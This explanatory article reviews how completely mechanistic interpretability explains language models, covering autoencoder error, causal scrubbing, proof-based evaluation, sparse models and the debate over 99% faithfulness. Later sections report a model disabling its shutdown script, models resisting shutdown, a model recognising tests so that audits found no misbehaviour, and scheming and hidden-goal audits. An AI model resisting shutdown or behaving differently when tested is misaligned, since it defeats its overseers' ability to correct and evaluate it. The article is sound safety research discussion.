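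| Study | Features tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Li and Subramani, 2026 | 26-layer Gemma model | 6–53%, depending on the layer |
| Zhuo and colleagues, November 2026 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.1% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. For example, Li and Subramani measured autoencoders on the residual stream, while the other rows are for transcoders and MLP outputs.

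Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, also measured how much of the influence on a prediction goes through features instead of error nodes. On 100 prompts, their *completeness score* was 0.902, so about 90% of the direct influence on a typical important node came from something other than an error. The *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output that starts at the input instead of at an error node, was 0.617.

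The two scores differ because errors enter at every step. If 10% of the influence on each node comes from errors, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence is free of them after five steps. So about 40% of the influence in these graphs begins at a node that nobody can interpret.

Larger sets of features reduce the error, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers it by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features.

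Making autoencoders larger may never remove all of the error. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the error is best described by a curve that levels off above zero as autoencoders grow. For one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the researchers divided the unexplained part into features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, error that is a linear function of the activation, and nonlinear error. The nonlinear error is harder to break down into new features, but it still affects the model's loss in proportion to its size.

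A small error doesn't guarantee that the features are right either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; one found only three. The fourth found 99.9% of the features. On more realistic data, in which some features were much more common than others, all four explained 71% of the variance, but the best found only 43% of the features.

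A full set of neurons has no reconstruction error because it reproduces the MLP exactly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the subject-verb test on Llama 3.1 8B and argues that neurons can also give small circuits. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), the full set of neurons has a replacement score of 1, but with only 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another didn't. Researchers can therefore eliminate reconstruction error only if they accept many more units to interpret.

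These graphs also leave out some things that error nodes don't capture. Ameisen and colleagues take the model's attention patterns as given, so their graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" makes the model predict "Sally", but not that a head attended to it by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". The standard account of induction also did worst on this matching step.

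### Dividing up the weights instead

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke down a model's weights instead of its activations. They wrote each weight matrix in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters as a sum of simple pieces. They trained these pieces so that the model would need as few as possible on any input and would still work with any combination of the others removed. The method covers both the attention layers and the MLPs.

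At each position in the text, the method judged about 205 of nearly 10,000 active pieces to be important. With only those pieces, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. With all the pieces, the loss was 2.72, which the original model had reached after 82%. The pieces judged unimportant therefore contribute much of what the model learned later in training.

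The researchers also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the pieces deemed unimportant. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160 steps, so these pieces can matter a great deal in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good explanation has to survive every such attack, but it is unclear how many it should survive.

### Three ways to read the remainder

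One reading is that the named algorithm is basically correct and only lacks some details. If so, a few short additions should recover most of the score, and the improved explanation should also work on new inputs. The correction to the count test for parentheses fits this reading well, since it added only one condition.

On another reading, the model uses a large set of heuristics, and the named algorithm is one of them. If so, an explanation should work well on some recognisable groups of inputs and badly on others, and the model should often succeed where the named algorithm fails. The indirect object results seem to fit this reading better. GPT-2 small uses partly different signals depending on which name comes first, and the object being given affects some of its mistakes. It also gets most sentences right when both names are repeated, which the named algorithm can't explain.

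Finding that a model uses different components for different groups of inputs doesn't show that the groups need different rules, because different components may do the same job, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Researchers could show that the rules differ by, for example, finding a change to the model that has opposite effects on the groups.

Another possibility is that much of the computation has no short description. If so, the score should keep rising slowly as the explanation gets longer, and changing the units shouldn't help much. Turner and colleagues found millions of helpful connections, which is consistent with this, but they have tested only one set of units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a failed search doesn't prove there is no short description, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong layer or learned too few features. It adds that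 useful features in some models don't imply that every behaviour has a compact circuit.

The most direct evidence would be a record of how the score rises as people add claims to an explanation, and Redwood's induction experiments come close to providing one. Excluding the version that stopped scrubbing four heads, the gain from each revision shrank from 27 points to three, and the last three points required a list of special cases. For this model, at least, the standard account seems basically correct but leaves out some important general claims and many minor exceptions.

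## Are there models that a short explanation covers almost completely?

Short explanations cover a few models almost completely. These are networks that researchers built to run a known algorithm, small networks that do one mathematical task, and models that researchers trained to be simple.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Totals wrap round to 0 after 112, so 100 + 30 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

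The network represents each number as a position on a circle. At frequency k, the number n is at an angle of 360 × k × n / 113 degrees. At frequency 14, ignoring full turns, 100 is at 140° and 30 is at 258°. These angles add up to 398°, which is equivalent to 38°, the angle for 17.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle. Its attention and MLP layers then add the angles using the identity

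cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the corresponding one for sines. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores 1, the maximum.

One frequency isn't enough, because at frequency 14 the number 25 is only 3° from 17. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, these would be the scores for three possible answers:

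| Frequency | 17 | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by keeping or deleting the parts it names:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
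| Keep only the ten MLP directions for the five sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |

If a uniform guess, with a loss of 4.73, counts as 0%, the five frequencies recover 100% of the loss, and the rest of the network slightly increases the loss. Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

In a comment on Redwood Research's post introducing causal scrubbing, Lawrence Chan reported that he had tested this account with his own version of the method and that it held up quite well. He didn't give a score, and he had helped develop the account.

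The explanation works so well partly because training removed almost everything else. The network memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data and built the trigonometric algorithm over the next 8,000. It discarded the memorised answers only after that. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, drove this last stage. Networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure didn't learn to add pairs they hadn't seen. At 9,000 passes, the same explanation would have missed the memorised answers, which still affected the output.

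### Two algorithms for the same networks

Researchers then disagreed about a similar task. A network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects and has to output the single permutation equivalent to doing one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses this task. Its networks train on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and have to work out the rest.

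In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. To score a possible answer, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes that answer, then adds the diagonal entries of the result. With ordinary 5 × 5 permutation matrices, this sum counts the objects that end up where they started. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. The network uses smaller matrices, but the principle is the same. This hypothesis extends the account of modular addition, where the matrices are rotations.

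*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and proposed that it works by elimination, using *cosets*. Here, cosets are sets such as the 24 permutations that move object 2 to place 4.

A neuron can check for this set by comparing two places. The permutation that acts first moves object 2 to some place i, and the other moves whatever is in some place j to place 4, so object 2 ends up in place 4 only if i and j are the same. The neuron assigns a number to each place and subtracts the number for i from the number for j. If the result is positive, the places differ, so the neuron favours answers outside the set. Many such neurons together can rule out every wrong answer.

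Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on the network. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on a model that couldn't be using cosets in this way, and the results still supported the coset account. They therefore tried to settle the dispute with a different kind of test.

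### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation of a model by using it to prove that the model has at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a guarantee closer to the true accuracy, or both.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4, so with the input 50, 48, 20 and 10, the 50 gets about 92% of the attention.

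Running a model on all 17 million possible inputs can prove its accuracy without any explanation. Knowing the mechanism allows shorter proofs. For example, because the head averages what it copies, a model that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on mixtures of those inputs. The shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mostly on the size of the number attended to, and they assume the worst case for anything they don't calculate.

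| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Dimensions left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Avoid checking every set of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also use a cheaper approximation of the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column shows the estimated number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour. Proofs that rely more heavily on the explanation leave fewer free parameters, but they give weaker guarantees because the models follow the explanation only approximately. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually stronger for models whose attention matched the explanation more closely.

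This score avoids one weakness of causal scrubbing, which is that a false hypothesis can recover 100% of the loss. The proof must be valid whatever the explanation says, so a mistake in the explanation can't produce a false guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the score rewards both simplicity and accuracy.

### What the proofs found in the permutation networks

Wu and colleagues found that the two earlier groups had each noticed something true about individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In one common case, a network represents permutations of five objects as rotations and reflections of a four-dimensional space. These rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in the same way that the permutations rearrange the objects. Each neuron uses an ordered pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for each of the 25 pairs.

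This accounts for both the matrices and the cosets. It also explains the earlier puzzle of why networks often learn this representation but rarely learn another with the same number of dimensions. The other needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to prove the accuracy of each:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
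|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The failed proofs reflected real gaps in the explanation. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks were missing some pairs of vectors or combined them inconsistently. Among the 55% of networks without these irregularities, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

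The 0% for the coset account is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues had to turn this rival account into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. Although a strong guarantee from a short proof is good evidence for an explanation, a weak one may only mean that nobody has found the right proof. The matrix account gave no useful short proof either, because it didn't specify how the neurons multiply the matrices.

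### Why noise blocks short proofs

No explanation matches a network exactly, and a proof has to cover the worst case, where the errors do as much damage as possible. With causal scrubbing's random swaps, small errors often cancel. Suppose 100 errors each raise or lower a logit by 0.1. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the model will almost always be right, but a proof can't guarantee this without more information about the errors.

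In the model that Gross and colleagues studied, the matrix that determines attention is very simple, since its strongest component is about 620 times as large as the next. But it is a product of several other matrices. When the researchers simplified each of these separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless.

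The researchers could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that makes the proof longer. They could instead look for a reason why the errors don't build up, but they suspect that there is often no short one. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, much as the Alignment Research Center does with AlgZoo.

The same difficulty appears in modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues had not explained how the MLP does its part of the calculation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied this in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), using networks that pay equal attention to both numbers. These networks average the two positions on the circle. The average points at half the sum of the two angles, so the MLP has to double that angle.

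Yip and colleagues found that the MLP does this by approximating an integral. If θ is half the total angle and γ is the angle of a possible answer, then over a full circle

∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − γ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes something like one thin rectangle under the curve. The rectangles add up to roughly the right-hand side, which is largest for the right answer.

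In the paper's main network, the approximation error was only 3–5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The best proven bound on that error was much looser, at 48–70%, because the proof couldn't efficiently account for how gaps and overlaps between the rectangles cancel.

They also found that the earlier account described the main algorithm well but missed a useful part, even though this kind of network is among the most closely studied. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction. The neurons compensate by also responding weakly at twice their main frequency. Later work, including *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) and *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, argues that networks that appear to use different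 methods share one algorithm at a more abstract level.

So far, researchers have mostly written these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main bottleneck for larger models, and proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder.

### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a language model to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

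Each of the 20 test tasks requires the model to choose between two ways to continue some code. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must choose the right operation for a variable, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 86%. Each node was a single neuron or channel, and each edge was a single nonzero weight. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

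The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. This account covers the whole circuit, down to individual weights.

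The researchers tested whether the circuits were sufficient by mean-ablating everything else, and whether they were necessary by ablating the circuits themselves. The sufficiency test is somewhat generous, because the search looked for circuits that did the task well, whether or not they made the same predictions as the full model. A final step also rescaled each circuit's logits to improve its loss, and the researchers weren't sure that this was justified in general.

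The researchers acknowledge that the circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. They tested whether activations with the same supposed meaning were interchangeable by allowing each node only two values. This worked for some tasks but not others. In the circuit that tracks nested lists, for example, one node needs three values, one each for text outside a list, in a simple list and in a nested list.

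Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

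They therefore also tried to use sparse models to study ordinary dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but don't show that the sparse circuit explains most of what the dense model does.

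A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether single weights can be explained without first choosing a task. It covered OpenAI's sparse coding model, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models.

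### What made these cases possible

The mathematical tasks have exact rules and few possible inputs, so researchers can check an explanation on every case. The networks also have no other task, and training favoured simple solutions. These advantages don't guarantee a nearly complete explanation. The parenthesis classifier is also small and has a precise task, but its detailed explanation scored 72%, and the best account of permutation networks failed for about half of them.

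Weight-sparse models are closer to ordinary language models because they learn many behaviours at once. But the researchers fully interpreted circuits for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each took about a day of work. Even in these circuits, the components do more than the explanation covers. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In the nested-list circuit, six channels have 283 connections, and the researchers doubted that they could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

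In an ordinary language model, components usually have many more connections, and there is no complete list of inputs to check. Buck Shlegeris wrote in a later comment on Redwood Research's post that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that he didn't expect interpretability research to produce one. Gao and colleagues are more optimistic and hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, though they accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

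## How complete must an explanation be to be useful?

The score an explanation needs depends on its use. A partial explanation can be enough to find inputs that make a model fail. Ruling out a hidden mechanism may take a more complete explanation than anyone has produced for an ordinary language model.

### Why Redwood left interpretability

Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing causal scrubbing. In a January 2024 review of the work, Buck Shlegeris wrote that its core contribution was negative results, which had led Redwood to stop. He said that induction heads had turned out not to be the simple circuit many people described, and that the results for indirect object identification were mediocre. He was glad Redwood had stopped and wished it had never tried to produce faithful explanations.

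Shlegeris thinks faithful explanations of real models are infeasible, so measuring faithfulness no longer seems very important to him. He would judge work on model internals by its results on practical tasks, such as getting good performance from a strong model under weaker supervision, or detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

He suspected that few researchers had adopted causal scrubbing partly because it makes explanations look bad. Lawrence Chan agreed that the low scores had put people off, but said researchers had used it with some success on very small models.

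### The case for 99%

Shlegeris and his Redwood colleague Ryan Greenblatt debated these questions with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). Greenblatt argued that an explanation of a large language model needs to recover about 99% of its performance.

He roughly estimates that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, describes a model no better than GPT-3.5. As in Lawrence Chan's example of a 93.7% score, the last few percentage points can account for most of the difference between a strong model and a much weaker one. If the dangerous abilities are among the newest, an explanation could score 90% and omit all of them.

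Nanda replied that the gist of a mechanism, or one important part of it, may be enough to be useful. He expects models to be large stacks of boring heuristics that interact in complicated ways, so he would be surprised if any explanation got close to 99%. He found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling, but suggested that GPT-4 is mainly better in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers could learn a lot by explaining those places, even if the overall score stayed low.

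They also disagreed about what a low score means. Nanda suspected that clumsy ablations cause some of the damage, while the Redwood side thought the explanations might be wrong in important ways. Later work supports both views. Li and Janson found that the choice of replacement values for ablated activations accounts for much of the measured damage, and Zhang and colleagues traced many of the indirect object circuit's errors to a real connection the circuit leaves out.

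The participants discussed a test that would avoid part of this dispute. Researchers would choose a task that small models can't do, then look for a circuit that preserves 80% of a large model's advantage over a small one. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected this to fail, and Nanda wasn't very optimistic either.

### Precision about a few variables

In comments on the dialogue, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that explanations should be highly precise but need not be complete. He wanted researchers to look for a small set of variables that almost fully determines some other part of the computation, so that they could ignore everything else when studying that part. He thought 99% was a reasonable everyday standard, though some cases might need many more nines. Such a finding would be useful even before anyone knew the full mechanism, because it would rule out many other influences.

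Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that circuit research already tries to do this. But a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to recover 99% of the loss, even for a single behaviour. In Uyar's later tests on indirect objects, even the smallest circuits that passed contained about four fifths of GPT-2 small's components.

Wentworth blamed primitive methods for the unexplained part and recommended studying it repeatedly until the score reaches 99%. Shah guessed that the models themselves are messy, in which case small circuits won't reach 99% even with better methods. He was still optimistic about interpretability because he wasn't convinced that useful applications require 99%.

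Greenblatt had listed several ways in which interpretability might help without reaching 99%, each with a reservation:

| Hope | Greenblatt's reservation |
|---|---|
| Explain only the components that matter for safety, but explain them almost fully | This may require understanding the other components too |
| Explain tasks on which GPT-4 is far better than GPT-3.5 | These tasks also involve much of the model |
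| Rule out bad behaviour without understanding much | The unexplained part may contain a lot that matters |
| Try the methods on practical tasks | Worth doing, but researchers should start soon |

Sam Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, guessed that most researchers in the field had never relied on explaining nearly everything, even if they sometimes said otherwise. He thought the real disagreement was about whether Greenblatt's list was complete and whether his reservations were convincing.

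### What different uses require

A partial explanation works best for finding failures, because researchers can check its predictions by running the model. For example, Wang and colleagues' algorithm correctly predicted that GPT-2 small would make more mistakes when Mary is also mentioned twice. The circuit scored only 50% under causal scrubbing but was enough to find this weakness. Researchers could not use it to predict how often the model would fail, or that some errors would depend on the object being given.

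A rough explanation can also be enough to edit one behaviour. Marks described a study of a bird image classifier whose training data contained misleading cues that happened to correlate with the correct labels. The researchers worked out roughly which attention heads dealt with texture, colour or location, then ablated those most likely to respond to the misleading cues. The edited classifier generalised as they wanted, without better training data.

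Greenblatt thought this worked because the task was easy enough that the model could still do it after losing many of its parts. On a harder task, removing everything that looks related to an unwanted feature might destroy useful abilities or miss other components that do the same thing. He also asked whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

One such method is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a particular kind of information. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described using probes to detect harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. The jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing, but its activations still showed that the request was harmful. Probes don't require a circuit, and they take little enough compute to run on every request. Nanda cautioned that people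 hadn't yet had much chance to try to defeat them.

Ruling out a hidden mechanism requires a far more complete explanation, since the mechanism could be in whatever the explanation omits. The main concern is *scheming*, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The sceptics in the dialogue argued that even a complete explanation might not settle the question, because if it were an enormous program, people might understand every line and still not foresee what the lines do together. Nanda agreed that listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive would require an explanation that is something like 99.9% complete.

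In a related test, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most teams succeeded, and one that used a sparse autoencoder won easily. Partial understanding was therefore enough to find a mechanism that existed. But the test doesn't show that failing to find a hidden goal would have justified concluding that there wasn't one.

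The task may also have been easier than a real audit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) notes that the teams had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search. Greenblatt had foreseen that tests of this kind are hard to make realistic, because a goal planted only by ordinary training may be easier to find than one that arises naturally, while researchers who can use any method may hide the goal in ways that defeat tools that would have worked on a real case.

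*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a post that predates the dialogue, used the indirect object circuit to question how reverse-engineering arbitrary circuits would help anyone audit a model for deception.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had moved much closer to Shlegeris's view of how to judge research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, tasks on current models that stand in for problems the researchers expect with future ones.

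Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tests for misaligned behaviour found none, but largely because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations as it ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did this without a detailed account of how Sonnet recognises a test. In a talk on the pivot, Nanda said that the field's earlier pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this.

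The DeepMind team acknowledges that the subtracted vector in this example might itself contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the bad behaviour. The team doubts that this happened, but it is harder to rule out because the vector is only partly understood.

Studying sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 also influenced the team. The researchers found designs that reproduced activations more accurately, but they couldn't say how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would let them do. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler methods usually did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

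Sometimes researchers didn't need to examine a model's internals to explain its behaviour. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not extend to other models.

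The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Its successes came from the legible part, and it is willing to leave the rest unexplained. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he doesn't expect any other method to do so either. In his summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, should help if other techniques fill the gaps. This standard is much looser than Greenblatt's, though it concerns concepts instead of loss.

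### Defences of full reverse engineering

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the original goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger, and pragmatic methods to printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with many wrong assumptions. Understanding the mechanism may also help people predict when a safety method will stop working on a new kind of model.

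Gao accepts that current explanations are far from complete. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as an opportunity, because it leaves plenty of room to measure progress, and wants the field to reward rigour more. A realistic intermediate goal would be a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1.

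One commenter objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a reliable answer to one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to be more reliable than pragmatic methods. Another, more sympathetic commenter argued that when developers train or select models against a warning signal, they encourage models that hide what the signal detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause of the warning.

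Richard Ngo criticised the pragmatic approach for a different reason. He argued that people can rarely predict how a major scientific discovery will be useful, so choosing projects by their expected payoff may prevent the most important discoveries. The DeepMind team concedes that he might be right and wants part of the field to continue with basic science. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers always compare interpretability with cheaper methods that ignore the internals, they will end up selecting projects for winning that comparison rather than for producing understanding.

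AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* also objects to the goal itself, arguing that it may not be possible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Christopher Potts is more hopeful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can inspect them completely.

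### Are the neurons already clean?

The dispute reached a wider public in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the early evidence that neurons combine unrelated concepts. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, found one main function for about 90%, two related functions for 7%, and no explanation for 2–4%.

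Other researchers were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of an MIT Technology Review article (2026), Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture. According to 商傳媒 (2026), his reason was that describing each neuron approximately is not the same as understanding the whole network.

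Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have a recognisable job. That count doesn't show how well the model would perform if short descriptions replaced the neurons, and small errors in many descriptions could add up.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. For each token, the researchers kept only the strongest 8% or so of neurons in the active parts of a Qwen model, and the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.1 nats, that is an increase of 0.06. If a loss of 10 counted as 0% recovered, as in Chan's example, this result would count as about 99% recovered. But the remaining neurons kept their real activations, so the experiment shows how few neurons the model needs at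 a time, not whether people's descriptions of them are accurate enough.

The number of neurons that people would have to understand also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons.

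testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, sets Goodfire's claims against one of the field's original aims, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone observes it. A good score on ordinary text is weak evidence for that purpose. Li and colleagues' parenthesis classifiers all scored at least 99% on ordinary strings, yet they disagreed widely about the kind of string that was missing from their training data.
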